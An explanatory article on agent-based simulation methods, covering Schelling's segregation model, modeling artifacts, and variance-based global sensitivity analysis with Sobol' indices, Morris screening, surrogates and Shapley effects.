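# Global sensitivity analysis and equifinality in agent-based simulations

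## What is an agent-based simulation, and when is its result an artifact?

An agent-based model is a computer simulation of many interacting agents, which may stand for households, traders, birds or people with an infection. Each agent follows a behavior rule, a procedure that determines what it does in a given situation. The modeler records the macro pattern, the regularity that appears across the whole population, such as a segregated city, a price level or a crash. Researchers use these models when they cannot solve the mathematics of the interactions or run experiments on the society itself.

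A modeler makes many choices in building a simulation, and any of them might be responsible for the pattern it produces. Global sensitivity analysis is one way to find out which, by varying all the model's inputs together and measuring how much of the variation in the result each input accounts for. A related difficulty is equifinality, where different rules or parameter values lead to the same macro pattern, so we cannot tell from the pattern alone what produced it.

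### Schelling's board

The usual example is a model of housing segregation that the economist Thomas Schelling worked out by hand. In *Dynamic Models of Segregation*, Schelling (1971) scattered counters of two colors over a checkerboard, left some squares empty, and moved the counters according to a rule. Each counter is an agent, and its neighborhood is the eight squares around it. An agent is content if at least half of its neighbors are of its own color, not counting empty squares. A discontented agent moves to the nearest empty square that meets this demand, with distance counted in horizontal and vertical steps. The agents take turns until no agent wants to move.

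A board of sixteen squares is enough to show the process. Here there are six agents of each kind and four empty squares.

```
       start              after three moves

     A B C D                  A B C D
 1   X X . O              1   X X . O
 2   X O . O              2   X X O O
 3   . X O X              3   . X O .
 4   X . O O              4   X . O O
```

Three agents are discontented at the start. The O at B2 has one like neighbor out of five, the X at B3 has two out of five, and the X at D3 has none out of four. Suppose they move in reading order. The O at B2 steps right to C2, where three of its six neighbors are O's. The X at B3 still has two like neighbors out of five and could satisfy itself by moving one step to either B2 or A3. The rule allows either move; in the diagram, the X moves up to B2. The X at D3, by now next to five O's, moves two steps left to B3, where three of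 its six neighbors are X's.

Every agent is now content, and the two kinds occupy opposite halves of the board. The average agent's share of like neighbors has risen from 60 to 81 percent. If the X at B3 had chosen A3 instead, one agent would be in a different square, but the two kinds would be just as separated.

No agent demanded segregation, and alternating diagonal lines of the two colors would give everyone an even mix and leave everyone content. On Schelling's board of 13 rows and 16 columns, 43 of the 138 agents were discontented at the start, and like neighbors made up about half of the average neighborhood. In one of his finished boards, like neighbors made up about four-fifths, and the number of agents with no neighbor of the other color had risen from 13 to 54. Segregation was slight when agents wanted only about a third of their neighbors to be like themselves, with fewer than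 1.5 like neighbors for every unlike one, compared with more than four when they wanted half. Other researchers have since altered the rule in many ways. *The Varieties of Schelling Model Experience* (Boke, Sorochkin and colleagues, 2025) compares 54 versions, some of which never segregate.

### Seeds, replicates and the parts of a model

The demanded fraction, the size of the board and the share of empty squares are parameters, numbers the modeler sets before the run. The starting positions are random, but the computer generates its random numbers by a fixed procedure. Epstein (2005), in *Remarks on the Foundations of Agent-Based Generative Social Science*, describes a common one, which multiplies the last number by a constant, adds a second constant, divides by a third constant and keeps the remainder. The number that starts the sequence is the random seed. With a multiplier of 5, an increment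 of 3 and a divisor of 16, the seed 7 yields 6, 1, 8, 11 and so on, every time. Anyone who saves the seed can therefore repeat a run exactly.

A replicate is a run with the same settings and a different random seed. Modelers need many replicates because a single run may show a result that would occur only once in a thousand runs. They can base the number on how precise an estimate they need. For example, *Towards Agentic Agent-based Models* (Blando, Guerrazzi and colleagues, 2026) uses MultiVeStA, a program that keeps launching independent runs until the estimated average is as precise as the user requested.

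Replicates account for chance but not for the modeler's choices, which are the same in every replicate. Borgonovo, Pangallo and colleagues (2022), in *Sensitivity analysis of agent-based models*, sort those choices into types that are easy to apply to Schelling's board.

| Part of the model | On Schelling's board | One possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Agents demand half like neighbors; about 30 percent of squares are empty | Agents demand a third |
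| Behavior rules | A discontented agent moves to the nearest satisfactory square | It moves to any empty square, at random |
| Other procedures | The agents start in random positions and take turns from the upper left | All agents of one color move before the other color starts |
| Other assumptions | The space is a grid of squares with edges | The cells are hexagons |

Borgonovo and colleagues place principles above all of these, meaning the general ideas behind a model, such as the idea that people care who lives next door. They leave principles out of sensitivity analysis because, they argue, a modeler who changes a principle has built a different model, though they admit that the line is not always easy to draw. The change to the behavior rule in the table also occurs in practice, so two programs called Schelling's model can have agents that behave differently. The version that comes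 with Mesa, a popular Python library for agent-based simulation, sends a discontented agent to a random empty cell without checking whether the agent will be content there.

### Errors and artifacts

Some of these choices express the theory, and others are needed only to make the program run. Galán, Izquierdo and colleagues (2009), in *Errors and Artefacts in Agent-Based Modelling*, call these core and accessory assumptions, respectively. In Schelling's model, the preference for like neighbors is core. The rule for breaking the tie between B2 and A3 on the small board is accessory, because a person moving counters can pick either square without thinking about it, but a program needs an instruction.

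Galán and colleagues define an artifact as a significant result caused by an accessory assumption that the modeler wrongly believes to be unimportant. Suppose a modeler uses square cells, assumes their shape does not matter, and reports a striking pattern. If the pattern vanishes on hexagonal cells, it was an artifact. On this definition, an artifact stops being one once someone discovers it, because the mistake lies in the modeler's explanation of the result.

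A programming error, by contrast, is a mismatch between the program and what its developer thinks it is. For example, a developer may intend to update every agent but write a loop that skips some of them. A subtler case can arise because standard machines store most decimals only approximately, so 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.2 comes out slightly below zero. An agent whose rule is to leave when its balance turns negative would then leave when its balance should be exactly zero. Galán and colleagues stress that whether this is an error depends on the developer's intention. It is one if the developer meant to use ordinary arithmetic.

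Errors and artifacts call for different checks. Careful testing can expose an error, as can having a second team rewrite the program from the same specification. These checks may miss an artifact, because a faithful copy reproduces the accessory assumption. Finding an artifact requires changing that assumption and running the model again.

Galan and Izquierdo (2005), in *Appearances Can Be Deceiving*, rebuilt political scientist Robert Axelrod's influential 1986 simulation of how social norms evolve. They found that they could get the opposite results by running it for longer, slightly modifying some of the parameters, or changing arbitrary assumptions. Only the dependence on arbitrary assumptions makes the result an artifact in the strict sense, which requires a hidden accessory choice, though dependence on a run length that nobody thought important comes close.

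It is not always obvious whether an assumption is part of the theory or was made for convenience. Schelling's theory is that people care about the color of their neighbors, but it doesn't specify how many neighbors a person has. He used the eight surrounding squares because they were convenient. When he enlarged the neighborhood, the tendency to segregate weakened, at least when demands were moderate and the two groups were roughly equal in size. So the *amount* of segregation on his board depends partly on a choice made for convenience, even if its existence does not. The fraction of like-colored neighbors that people demand also has a large effect, but that effect is a finding because the model is about those demands.

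A result is robust if it persists across a stated set of reasonable alternative parameters and rules. The set has to be stated because no result survives every change. Schelling tried different orders of moving and reported that the particular outcome depended very much on the order, but "the character of the outcome not very much." This was a modest claim of robustness to one accessory assumption, since he worked by eye, did not strictly follow any exact order, and warned that his samples were too small for serious generalization. Many later modelers have tested less, despite having fast computers. Borgonovo and colleagues cite a survey of two journals in which at least three-quarters of the papers from 2009 and 2010 contained no serious sensitivity analysis.

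### Growing a pattern and explaining it

A result that survives such checks may still not explain the real pattern it resembles. The best-known defense of agent-based models as explanations comes from Joshua Epstein, whose motto first read "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain its emergence." Epstein (1999), in *Agent-Based Computational Models And Generative Social Science*, aimed it at economists who show only that a pattern is an equilibrium, a state nobody has a reason to leave. Such a proof may explain why a pattern lasts, but it doesn't explain how a population of ordinary, short-sighted individuals got into it.

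The motto says that a pattern that has not been grown has not been explained. Epstein rejects the converse, that growing a pattern is enough to explain it. Rules that generate a pattern are a candidate explanation because they are sufficient to produce it, but they may still be absurd. One of Epstein's illustrations is a mathematical recipe that draws a convincing fern by placing the tip first, then a few outer branches, then a piece of root, which is not how any fern grows.

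A model's failure to reproduce a pattern is more informative than its success. Epstein and his collaborators simulated the Anasazi households of an Arizona valley from 800 to 1300 AD, using rules that depended only on farming conditions and other features of the environment. The simulated population crashed around 1300, as the real one did, but some households always stayed, while the real valley emptied. Epstein took this as a sign that something besides subsistence, perhaps institutions or culture, drove the last people out. But the team had tried only some of the possible environmental rules, and a different one might have emptied the valley.

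Schelling's model establishes that mild preferences *could* segregate a city. His 1971 paper set aside two other causes of segregation, organized exclusion and the sorting of people by income, and allowed that individual choice might rank only third among the three. As *Algorithmic Approaches to Sequential Decision-Making and Social Epistemology* (2026) also points out, the model does not show that preferences alone segregate real cities. Readers have often missed this limit. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, complain that the model seemed to make segregation a natural outgrowth of mutual dislike and left out structural racism and redlining, the practice of denying mortgages to whole districts. That complaint is fair about how people have used the model but less fair about Schelling, who wrote that "inferences about individual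 motives can usually not be drawn from aggregate patterns." He had evidence from his own board, where agents who wanted three neighbors of their own color and were indifferent to the other color produced much the same segregation as agents who insisted on half.

When several sets of rules generate the same pattern, Epstein recommends more research on individuals, such as psychological experiments on which rule people actually follow. In 2005 he thought this problem was mostly theoretical because, in his experience, it was hard to find even one set of rules that generated a given pattern. By 2023, in *Inverse Generative Social Science*, he was proposing that computers search for whole families of such rule sets.

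Rules are easier to study one by one when a person can read them, which is hard to do when the agents are run by language models. In such an agent, a large language model reads a prompt that describes the situation, often with a persona and a store of memories, and its reply becomes the agent's decision. Schelling's rule takes about thirty lines of Python in the Mesa version. A language model's reply depends on billions of internal parameters, and the same prompt can produce different replies, as Larooij and Törnberg point out. Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, add that quite different internal mechanisms can produce the same behavior, and that the explanations a model gives afterwards rarely reflect how it reached its answer. In *SocioVerse2* (2026), simulated households write down why they move or stay, for example that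 there are too few white residents nearby, and the paper treats these reasons as the mechanism behind the resulting segregation. But the reasons are further output from the same opaque system, so they need checking before they can count as the rule. Fan and colleagues instead use tools that pick out internal features, such as an attitude to risk, and strengthen or weaken them to see whether the agent's choices change. Another option is to limit what the language model does. Blando and colleagues kept Schelling's rule and had a language model do one job for one agent, classifying its neighbors as like or unlike. Some of the smaller models failed at this task. With a model that passed, the share of content agents over time did not measurably change.

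## How do variance-based indices show which inputs matter?

Parameters are the easiest choices in a simulation to test, because a modeler can change them without rewriting any code. A common test is to vary one parameter at a time from a baseline, returning it to its original value before changing the next. This works if each parameter has a separate effect on the result, but it can fail badly when parameters interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the value of another.

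### Changing one input at a time

A formula small enough to work by hand can stand in for the simulation:

```
Y = X1 + 2·X2·X3
```

Each input is equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1. The baseline is the center, where all three are 0. Moving X1 across its range moves Y from −1 to 1. Moving X2 or X3 alone changes nothing, because the other is 0 and their product stays at 0. Changing one input at a time from this baseline therefore misses the effect of X2 and X3, whose product adds 2 to Y when both are 1, twice the most X1 can add.

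A baseline away from the center would have exposed the effect, but the modeler can't know that in advance. The problem gets worse as the number of inputs grows. If the possible settings of three inputs form a cube with the baseline in the middle, every setting that a one-at-a-time test visits lies inside the largest ball that fits in the cube, which fills about 52 percent of it. With ten inputs, the corresponding ball fills only a quarter of one percent. *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* presents a geometric proof of this kind as a possibly definitive argument against one-at-a-time testing. In *Most published sensitivity analyses are wrong* (2016), published in UABDivulga, a research magazine of the Autonomous University of Barcelona, the sensitivity analysis specialist Andrea Saltelli estimated that 96 out of 100 analyses in 2014 failed to vary the inputs in combination.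 *Why so many published sensitivity analyses are false* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2019) reviewed highly cited papers and found a lower share, 42 percent, that did not explore the inputs properly.

### Splitting the variance

The variance-based form of global sensitivity analysis divides up the variance of the output, which is the average squared distance of the output from its mean. The mathematician Ilya Sobol' published the decomposition behind it in 1993. It requires independent inputs, so that knowing the value of one gives no information about the others. Any model with a finite output variance then splits into a constant, a term for each input, a term for each pair, and so on up to a term for all k inputs:

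```
Y = f0 + Σ fi(Xi) + Σ fij(Xi, Xj) + ... + f12...k(X1, ..., Xk)

f0  = E(Y)
fi  = E(Y | Xi) − f0
fij = E(Y | Xi, Xj) − fi − fj − f0
```

E(Y) is the average of Y. E(Y | Xi) is the average of Y when Xi stays at one value and all the other inputs vary. Each term subtracts whatever the simpler terms have already explained, so it averages to zero over any one of its own inputs. It follows that the terms are uncorrelated. For example, the product of f2 and f23 averages to zero over X3, because f2 doesn't depend on X3 and f23 averages to zero over it. The variances of uncorrelated terms add up:

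```
Var(Y) = Σ Vi + Σ Vij + ... + V12...k
```

Dividing each piece by Var(Y) turns it into a share, and the shares sum to 1. The first-order index of an input is the share of its own term. A full account would need 2^k − 1 shares, which is 1,023 for ten inputs, so Toshimitsu Homma and Saltelli proposed the total-order index in 1996 as a shortcut. It adds up every share in which the input takes part. With three inputs, the total-order index of X1 is S1 + S12 + S13 + S123. In general, with X~i standing for all the inputs except Xi:

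```
first-order:  Si = Var( E(Y | Xi) ) / Var(Y)

total-order:  Ti = E( Var(Y | X~i) ) / Var(Y)
```

The numerator of Ti is the variance that remains, on average, after the modeler fixes every input except Xi. If an input has a high first-order index, its true value is worth finding out, because the index is the share of the output variance that fixing the input would remove on average. If the total-order index is zero, the modeler can set the input anywhere in its range without affecting the output, but a first-order index of zero is not enough to justify this.

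In the example, each input has a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/3, so the calculation is short:

- The average of Y is 0.
- With X1 fixed, Y averages X1, so V1 = 1/3.
- With X2 fixed, Y averages 2·X2 times the mean of X3, which is 0, so V2 = 0. By the same argument, V3 = 0.
- The pair X2 and X3 contributes 2·X2·X3, so V23 = 4 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 4/9.
- Nothing remains for the other terms, so Var(Y) = 1/3 + 4/9 = 7/9.

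| Input | Change in Y when moved alone from the center | First-order index | Total-order index |
|---|---|---|---|
| X1 | From −1 to 1 | 3/7 | 3/7 |
| X2 | None | 0 | 4/7 |
| X3 | None | 0 | 4/7 |

X2 and X3 each have a larger total-order index than X1, although their first-order indices made them look irrelevant. The first-order indices sum to only 3/7 because the interaction between X2 and X3 accounts for the other 4/7 of the variance. The total-order indices sum to 11/7 because they count that interaction twice, once for X2 and once for X3.

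Interactions can also account for most of the variance in models that scientists use. In their paper on *sensobol*, a package for the programming language R, Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2021) analyzed a classic model of a population growing toward the maximum its environment can support. The first-order indices for the growth rate, the maximum and the starting population added up to only 0.26, while the interaction between the growth rate and the starting population accounted for 67 percent of the variance. The growth rate had a first-order index of 0.03 but a total-order index of 0.76. Puy and colleagues note that changing one parameter at a time would have missed the interaction.

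### Estimating the indices from runs

A simulation has no formula to average by hand, so modelers estimate the indices from a sample of runs. *Monte Carlo estimators of first-and total-orders Sobol' indices* (2020) describes Saltelli's sampling design as the most popular way to get both indices at once. It has four steps:

1. Draw two tables of random settings, A and B. Each has N rows, one per setting, and k columns, one per input.
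2. For each input i, copy A and replace column i with the same column from B. Call the result Ai.
3. Run the model on every row of A, of B and of the k swapped tables, which takes N(k + 2) runs.
4. Combine the outputs with the two formulas below.

A single row of the example, with made-up draws, shows the swap:

| Row | X1 | X2 | X3 | Y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From A | 0.5 | 0.8 | −0.5 | −0.30 |
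| From B | −0.2 | −0.6 | 0.4 | −0.68 |
| From A, with X1 from B | −0.2 | 0.8 | −0.5 | −1.00 |
| From A, with X2 from B | 0.5 | −0.6 | −0.5 | 1.10 |
| From A, with X3 from B | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.14 |

The default estimators in *sensobol* are one by Saltelli for the first-order index and one by Michiel Jansen for the total-order index:

```
Si ≈ [ (1/N)  · Σ f(B) · ( f(Ai) − f(A) ) ] / Var(Y)

Ti ≈ [ (1/2N) · Σ ( f(A) − f(Ai) )² ] / Var(Y)
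```

Here f is the model's output, the sums run over the N rows, and Var(Y) comes from the runs on A and B. For X2, the B run and the swapped run share only the value of X2. If X2 has an effect of its own, their outputs tend to be high together or low together, which makes the average product larger. Subtracting f(A), which shares no input values with B, removes the part of the product that comes from the mean of Y. For the total-order index, the A run and the swapped run differ only in X2, so any difference between their outputs comes from X2, including the part that depends on the current value of X3. Half the average squared difference between two independent draws is their variance. The row above contributes 0.98 to the total-order sum for X2, and over many rows the average approaches 4/9.

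The same row contributes −0.68 × 1.40, or about −0.95, to the first-order sum for X2. A true index can't be negative, but an estimate can, because some of the products are negative and cancel with the positive ones only over many rows. With 1,000 random rows, which take 5,000 runs, the estimate for X2 would typically miss the true value of 0 by about 0.04 and would fall below 0 about half the time. A small negative value usually means the true index is near zero, while a large one means N is too small.

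Modelers estimate this error with the bootstrap, which needs no further runs of the model. They draw N rows at random from the rows they already have, allowing repeats, and recompute the indices. After perhaps a thousand draws, the middle 95 percent of the values gives a confidence interval. On a standard test function with eight inputs, Puy and colleagues estimated the first-order index of the third input at 0.025, with an interval from −0.005 to 0.054, so they could not tell it from zero. They also estimate the indices of a dummy, an invented input that the model never uses. Any value above zero for the dummy is numerical error, so the modeler treats a real input as influential only if its index exceeds the dummy's.

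Jansen's formula sums squares, so it never gives a negative total-order index, but some other formulas do. Puy, Becker and colleagues tested eight formulas, including Jansen's, on randomly generated functions with 3 to 100 inputs (*A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis*, 2020). Jansen's was among the four best, whose rankings of the inputs typically had a correlation of about 0.9 with the true ranking. The other four typically had correlations of 0.35 or lower, and some of their estimates fell below 0 or above 1 and reversed the true order. The choice of formula can therefore matter as much as the number of runs.

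### Cheaper routes

The design requires a lot of computation for agent-based models, which also need replicates at every setting. With 13 inputs, 1,000 rows and 20 replicates, the modeler needs 300,000 runs. At one minute each, these would take a single processor about seven months.

Morris screening, which the statistician Max Morris introduced in 1991, is a rough first pass that repeats the one-at-a-time test from many starting points across the input space. At each point, the modeler moves one input by a small step and divides the change in output by the step size to get an elementary effect. The average of the effects' absolute values measures how much the input matters. The effects vary across the input space when the input interacts with others or acts nonlinearly, and their standard deviation measures this variation.

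In the example, the elementary effect of X1 is always 1. The effect of X2 is 2·X3, which is 1 when X3 is 0.5 and −1 when X3 is −0.5. The mean absolute effect is 1 for all three inputs. The standard deviation is 0 for X1 and about 1.15 for the other two, so the method shows that X2 and X3 behave differently from X1. It does not give shares of variance, and it can't distinguish an interaction from a curved response. Its advantage is that it needs relatively few runs. Newman, Naha and colleagues (2025) cite a rule of thumb of 10 to 100 runs per input in *Global sensitivity analysis workflows and rankings*.

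Another option is a surrogate model, a fast statistical approximation of the slow simulation. The modeler fits the surrogate to a limited number of simulation runs, then applies the Saltelli design to the surrogate, which takes almost no time to run. Some surrogates don't need this sampling. *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations* (2026) gives the example of polynomial chaos, which approximates the output as a sum of uncorrelated polynomials. The variance of each polynomial follows from its coefficient, just as the coefficient 2 in 2·X2·X3 led to 4/9 above. Bayesian surrogates can also give a range of plausible values for each index.

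*From Model-Based Screening to Data-Driven Surrogates* (Saves, Mastio and colleagues, 2026) combines screening with a surrogate to study an agent-based model of foxes, the bandicoots they hunt, and grass. The model has 13 parameters, and a run can end with both species alive, only the bandicoots alive, or both extinct. In a first set of 650 settings with five replicates each, 60 percent of runs ended with both species extinct. The team then narrowed the ranges of three parameters to avoid much of the region where this happened, ran 650 new settings with 20 replicates each, and trained a neural network to predict the outcome. For the predicted probability that both species survive, the energy a bandicoot gains from eating had a first-order index of 7.6 percent and a total-order index of 45.9 percent. A simple linear analysis of the same runs had attributed less than 0.1 percent of the variance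 to that parameter. Interactions accounted for 69 percent of the variance.

The second stage took 13,000 runs, far fewer than 300,000, but the indices describe the neural network directly and the simulation only indirectly. The network predicted 80 percent of outcomes correctly. Chance differences between replicates limited any predictor to about 90 percent, so roughly half of the network's errors were avoidable, and some of the smaller indices could reflect those errors.

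### How far the methods agree

A modeler who can't run the full design will want to know whether a method that needs less computation would give the same answer. Newman and colleagues compared seven methods: Morris screening, Sobol' indices, a method based on how the output varies with distance between settings, and four that fit a statistical model to the runs (linear regression, regression trees, random forests and Gaussian processes). They applied all seven to three environmental simulators, using 10,000 settings for each method except Gaussian processes, which could handle only 500. They measured agreement between the rankings with Kendall's W, which is 0 when the rankings have nothing in common and 1 when they are identical.

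| Simulator | Inputs varied | Output | Kendall's W |
|---|---|---|---|
| GR6J, river flow | 6 | Flow on one day | 0.80 |
| SimplyP, water quality | 13 | Dissolved phosphorus on one day | 0.89 |
| STICS, crop growth | 12 | Barley harvest | 0.83 |

For barley, every method ranked the same input first. Even linear regression ranked the inputs of GR6J much as the others did, although it explained only about 30 percent of the variation in river flow. But methods that rank inputs similarly can still differ on how much each input matters. In SimplyP, with each method's results scaled to sum to 1, the total-order Sobol' indices were 0.54 for the time that groundwater takes to drain and 0.14 for the groundwater's phosphorus concentration, while linear regression gave both 0.25. A team could therefore use the Sobol' indices, but not the regression, to decide which of the two to measure first.

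The methods agree partly because the distance-based method estimates the same quantity as the total-order index. Their agreement also depends on having enough runs. For SimplyP and STICS, some rankings changed when the team increased the number of settings from 3,000 to 10,000. All three simulators are deterministic, meaning the same inputs always give the same output, so the comparison doesn't show how well the methods would agree on an agent-based model. Newman and colleagues found the Sobol' indices the easiest to understand and the most informative about interactions.

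### Inputs that depend on each other

Independence is often unrealistic. In a model of a city, for instance, household income and rent would rise and fall together. Without independence, the decomposition is no longer unique and the indices are no longer shares of variance. As an extreme case, let Y = X1 + X2, where X2 always equals X1. Either input alone determines Y, so each has a first-order index of 1. But fixing one input also fixes the other, so each has a total-order index of 0. The first-order indices sum to 2, and each is larger than its total-order index, which can't happen when inputs are independent.

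If the dependent inputs form a natural group, the modeler can treat them as one input and compute a single index. Puy, Becker and colleagues did this in their comparison of estimators, where the number of runs and the number of inputs had become correlated. Iooss and Prieur (2017) point out in *Shapley effects for sensitivity analysis with correlated inputs* that this is unsatisfactory when the modeler needs a separate index for each input.

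Shapley effects assign each input a single share of the output variance, using a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Suppose the modeler learns the inputs one at a time and records how much each one increases the explained share of variance. An input's Shapley effect is its average increase over all possible orders. In the extreme case above, whichever input comes first explains all the variance and the other adds nothing, so each gets 1/2. In the three-input example, X2 adds nothing if it comes before X3 and 4/7 if it comes after, so its effect is 2/7. X3 also gets 2/7, and X1 gets 3/7.

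Shapley effects are never negative and always sum to 1, even for dependent inputs. When the inputs are independent, each one gets its first-order share plus an equal part of every interaction it takes part in, so its Shapley effect lies between its first-order and total-order indices. However, *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (2026) notes that the effects can't separate interaction from dependence. The 2/7 for X2 in the example comes from a pure interaction and the 1/2 in the extreme case from pure dependence, but the values alone don't show this. To sample the inputs, the modeler also has to know how they depend on each other, which is often harder than choosing a range for each.

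### Dependence on the chosen ranges

Every index describes the model over the ranges the modeler chose. In the three-input example, suppose the modeler learns that X3 can't be negative and narrows its range to between 0 and 1. The formula is the same, and the total variance is still 7/9. But X3 now averages 1/2 instead of 0, so X2 has an effect of its own, and its first-order index rises from 0 to 3/7. The total-order index of X3 falls from 4/7 to 1/7, so X3 now matters less than X1, when before it mattered more.

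The fox and bandicoot model also shows that the indices depend on the ranges chosen for the inputs. When the share of grassland open to hunting could vary from 0 to 100 percent, it accounted for 25.7 percent of the variance in outcomes in the linear analysis, more than any other parameter. After Saves and colleagues cut its range to between 0 and 30 percent and narrowed the ranges of two other parameters, it accounted for 3 percent in the same kind of analysis. Both figures are correct for their ranges, but a reader who saw only one could easily misjudge how much hunting matters.

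The shape of the distribution matters as well as its limits. A uniform distribution treats every value in a range as equally likely, and modelers often choose it because they know too little to prefer another. Puy and colleagues say that modelers should fully justify the choice.

Newman and colleagues call the choice of input ranges "an extremely crucial step" and made it with specialists in each simulator. In STICS, some settings gave the barley more leaf area than any real crop would have, so the team narrowed the ranges to exclude them. They also describe a more systematic approach, a sensitivity analysis of the sensitivity analysis. The modeler collects the ranges used in earlier studies, draws new ranges from that collection, and repeats the whole analysis for each draw to see whether the ranking of inputs changes. They did not try this because they found too few suitable studies of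 their simulators.

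## Where do these indices mislead in agent-based models?

Newman and colleagues compared deterministic simulators, whose outputs depend only on their inputs. Agent-based models are often stochastic, and many have a tipping point, a parameter value at which a small change moves the outcome to a different state, such as from a stable population to extinction. Near that point, the random seed can determine which state a run ends in. Variance can be a poor summary of such results, and so can any index that divides it up.

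### A population that can collapse

In 2016 three modelers ran three sensitivity analyses on the same small simulation to compare what they could learn from each. The agents live on a 33 by 33 grid whose opposite edges join. Food grows on each square up to a limit and spreads to neighboring squares. Each day an agent estimates how much food is on its own square and the four adjacent ones, then harvests, moves or rests, depending on how hungry it is and how crowded the squares are. An agent low on energy is likely to die, and one with plenty is likely to split into two. The output is the number of agents, averaged over days 500 to 1,000. The model has 15 parameters, including its starting conditions.

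The first analysis varied each of the 15 parameters one at a time across its whole range. Each sweep tested 11 values with ten replicates each, for 110 runs per parameter and 1,650 in all. In 11 of the sweeps, the population died out at one or more of the values tested.

Varying the rate at which food spreads shows how this happens. If food doesn't spread at all, squares that agents have stripped bare never recover, and the agents starve. As the rate rises, the population swings more widely. Somewhere between the baseline rate, 0.10, and 0.15, the swings become large enough to reach zero in some replicates but not in others. From 0.175 upward, every population eventually dies out. The 10,000 replicates run at 0.15 fell into two groups, one with no agents and one with around 100.

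For the second analysis, the team drew 1,000 random settings, ran each five times and fitted a linear formula to the results. The formula explained less than half of the variance, and one with 606 coefficients explained only 70 percent. Many settings led to extinction, while a few produced between 1,000 and 3,000 agents. The 14 largest of the 1,000 outputs accounted for a quarter of the variance, and the 61 largest for half. Any method that divides up this variance will mostly describe a few dozen unusual settings.

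The third analysis used 17,000 runs in a Saltelli design with 1,000 rows. The first-order indices summed to 0.46, so interactions accounted for more than half of the variance. Even with this many runs, some confidence intervals were wide and extended below zero. The energy needed for harvesting came out as influential, but its index could not show whether it caused extinctions, changed the size of surviving populations or affected only the few enormous populations. The sweep was more informative, showing that the population's swings grew until it collapsed when harvesting took little energy, and that the grid supported fewer agents when harvesting took a lot.

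### Whether to start with sweeps

The team recommended starting any sensitivity analysis of an agent-based model with sweeps, because they show the shape of each parameter's effect and where the tipping points are. Sobol' indices lose this information because they average over the whole input space. The team would add a global method only under certain conditions, including that the output is roughly normally distributed. The Sobol' decomposition works for any output with a finite variance, although guides to sensitivity analysis sometimes list normality as an assumption. The indices in the harvest model were valid shares of the variance, but the variance gave the modelers little information about what they wanted to know.

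The same experiment also supports using global methods. The enormous populations appeared only in the random sample. They required several parameters to take favorable values together, so no sweep from the baseline would have found them. Sweeps also don't show how common a result is. The baseline was a setting where the population usually survives, so extinction seemed to happen toward the ends of a range. In a later random sample of 1,000 settings from the same model, only 243 sustained a population, so extinction was the normal outcome over the ranges the team had chosen.

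The usefulness of sweeps therefore depends on how far the modeler trusts the baseline. If field measurements support it, sweeps around it describe the relevant part of the parameter space. The harvest model was not fitted to real data, so its baseline was one guess among many, and each tipping point could shift if the other 14 parameters changed. Sweeps are still a sensible first step because they take about a tenth of the computation of the Sobol' analysis.

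### The part that belongs to chance

With X standing for all the parameters together, the variance of the output splits into two parts:

```
Var(Y) = Var( E(Y | X) ) + E( Var(Y | X) )
```

The variance of a stochastic model's output has two parts. The first is the variance of the average result across parameter settings, which the parameters explain. The second is the average variance among replicates at the same setting, which comes from the random seeds.

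In the harvest model's random sample, random seeds accounted for 0.88 percent of the total variance. This figure understates the effect of chance near a tipping point because it is an average over the whole input space, where most settings are far from one. The few enormous populations also inflate the total variance, which makes the seeds' share smaller. When food spread at a rate of 0.15 and everything else stayed at baseline, whether the population went extinct or reached about 100 agents depended only on the seed.

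Many modelers analyze only the average of the replicates at each setting, which can hide the most important effect in the model. Suppose a parameter has two equally likely settings. Under setting A, every run ends with 50 agents. Under setting B, half the runs end with 100 agents and half with none. Both settings average 50 agents, so an analysis of averages finds no effect. The variance among replicates is 0 under A and 2,500 under B, which averages to 1,250, and all of it is attributed to the random seeds. The parameter's first-order index is therefore 0, even though moving from A to B gives the population an even chance of dying out.

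Leaving the replicates unaveraged causes a different error. *Advances in Surrogate Modeling for Biological Agent-Based Simulations* (Norton, Bergman and colleagues, 2025) describes a 12-parameter model of granulomas, the clumps of immune cells that form around tuberculosis bacteria, in which the variance-based method eFAST wrongly included the variance from the seeds in the total-order indices. The Saltelli design has the same weakness if every run gets a new seed. It estimates a total-order index from pairs of runs that should differ in only one input, but with different seeds their outputs also differ by chance. A parameter that the model never uses then gets a total-order index equal to the seeds' share of the variance instead of 0.

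Averaging the replicates removed this error in the granuloma model. But as Norton and colleagues note, an average represents the replicates well only if they cluster around a single value. The granuloma modelers preferred partial rank correlation, which measures how steadily the output rises or falls with each input. It took 300 runs, compared with 53,456 for eFAST. However, it can miss an effect that reverses direction. In the harvest model, for example, the population dies out when food spreads at either the lowest or the highest rate in the range.

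### Indices for each seed

Another approach is to compute the indices separately for each seed and average them afterwards. Hart, Alexanderian and Gremaud (2016), in *Efficient Computation of Sobol' Indices for Stochastic Models*, show with a formula that the order matters:

```
Y = μ + σ·W
```

Here W is the random variation between runs, normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The parameter μ sets the average result, and σ sets how much results vary between runs. Suppose μ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and σ between 1 and 3. Averaging over W first leaves only μ, so σ gets an index of 0, even if its range were a hundred times wider.

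If the random draw W is fixed at 1, then Y = μ + σ. The range of σ is twice as wide as that of μ, so σ contributes four times the variance and its index is 4/5. If W is fixed at 0.5, μ and σ contribute equally and the index for σ is 1/2. Averaged over W, the index for σ is about 0.56.

For a real simulation, Hart and colleagues fix a seed, run the model at several hundred parameter settings, fit a surrogate to the results and compute the surrogate's indices. They repeat this for other seeds and examine the distribution of the indices. About 200 seeds are enough for a fairly precise average, because an index always lies between 0 and 1 and so the standard error of the average can't exceed about 0.035 for any model.

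That figure leaves out the surrogate's own errors. The surrogate that Hart and colleagues chose tends to overstate the influence of important parameters and understate that of minor ones. Their version also has no interactions between parameters, so it yields only first-order indices. In agent-based models, reusing a seed also reproduces the same chance events only if each random number goes to the same event in every run. If a changed parameter causes one extra birth, the later random numbers may all go to different agents, and the two runs soon have little in common.

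### Making collapse the output

If the modeler cares about extinction, the simplest remedy is to make the probability of extinction the output. In the example with settings A and B, that probability is 0 under A and 1/2 under B, so the effect that disappeared from the averages becomes obvious. Saves and colleagues similarly analyzed the predicted probability that both species, foxes and bandicoots, survive.

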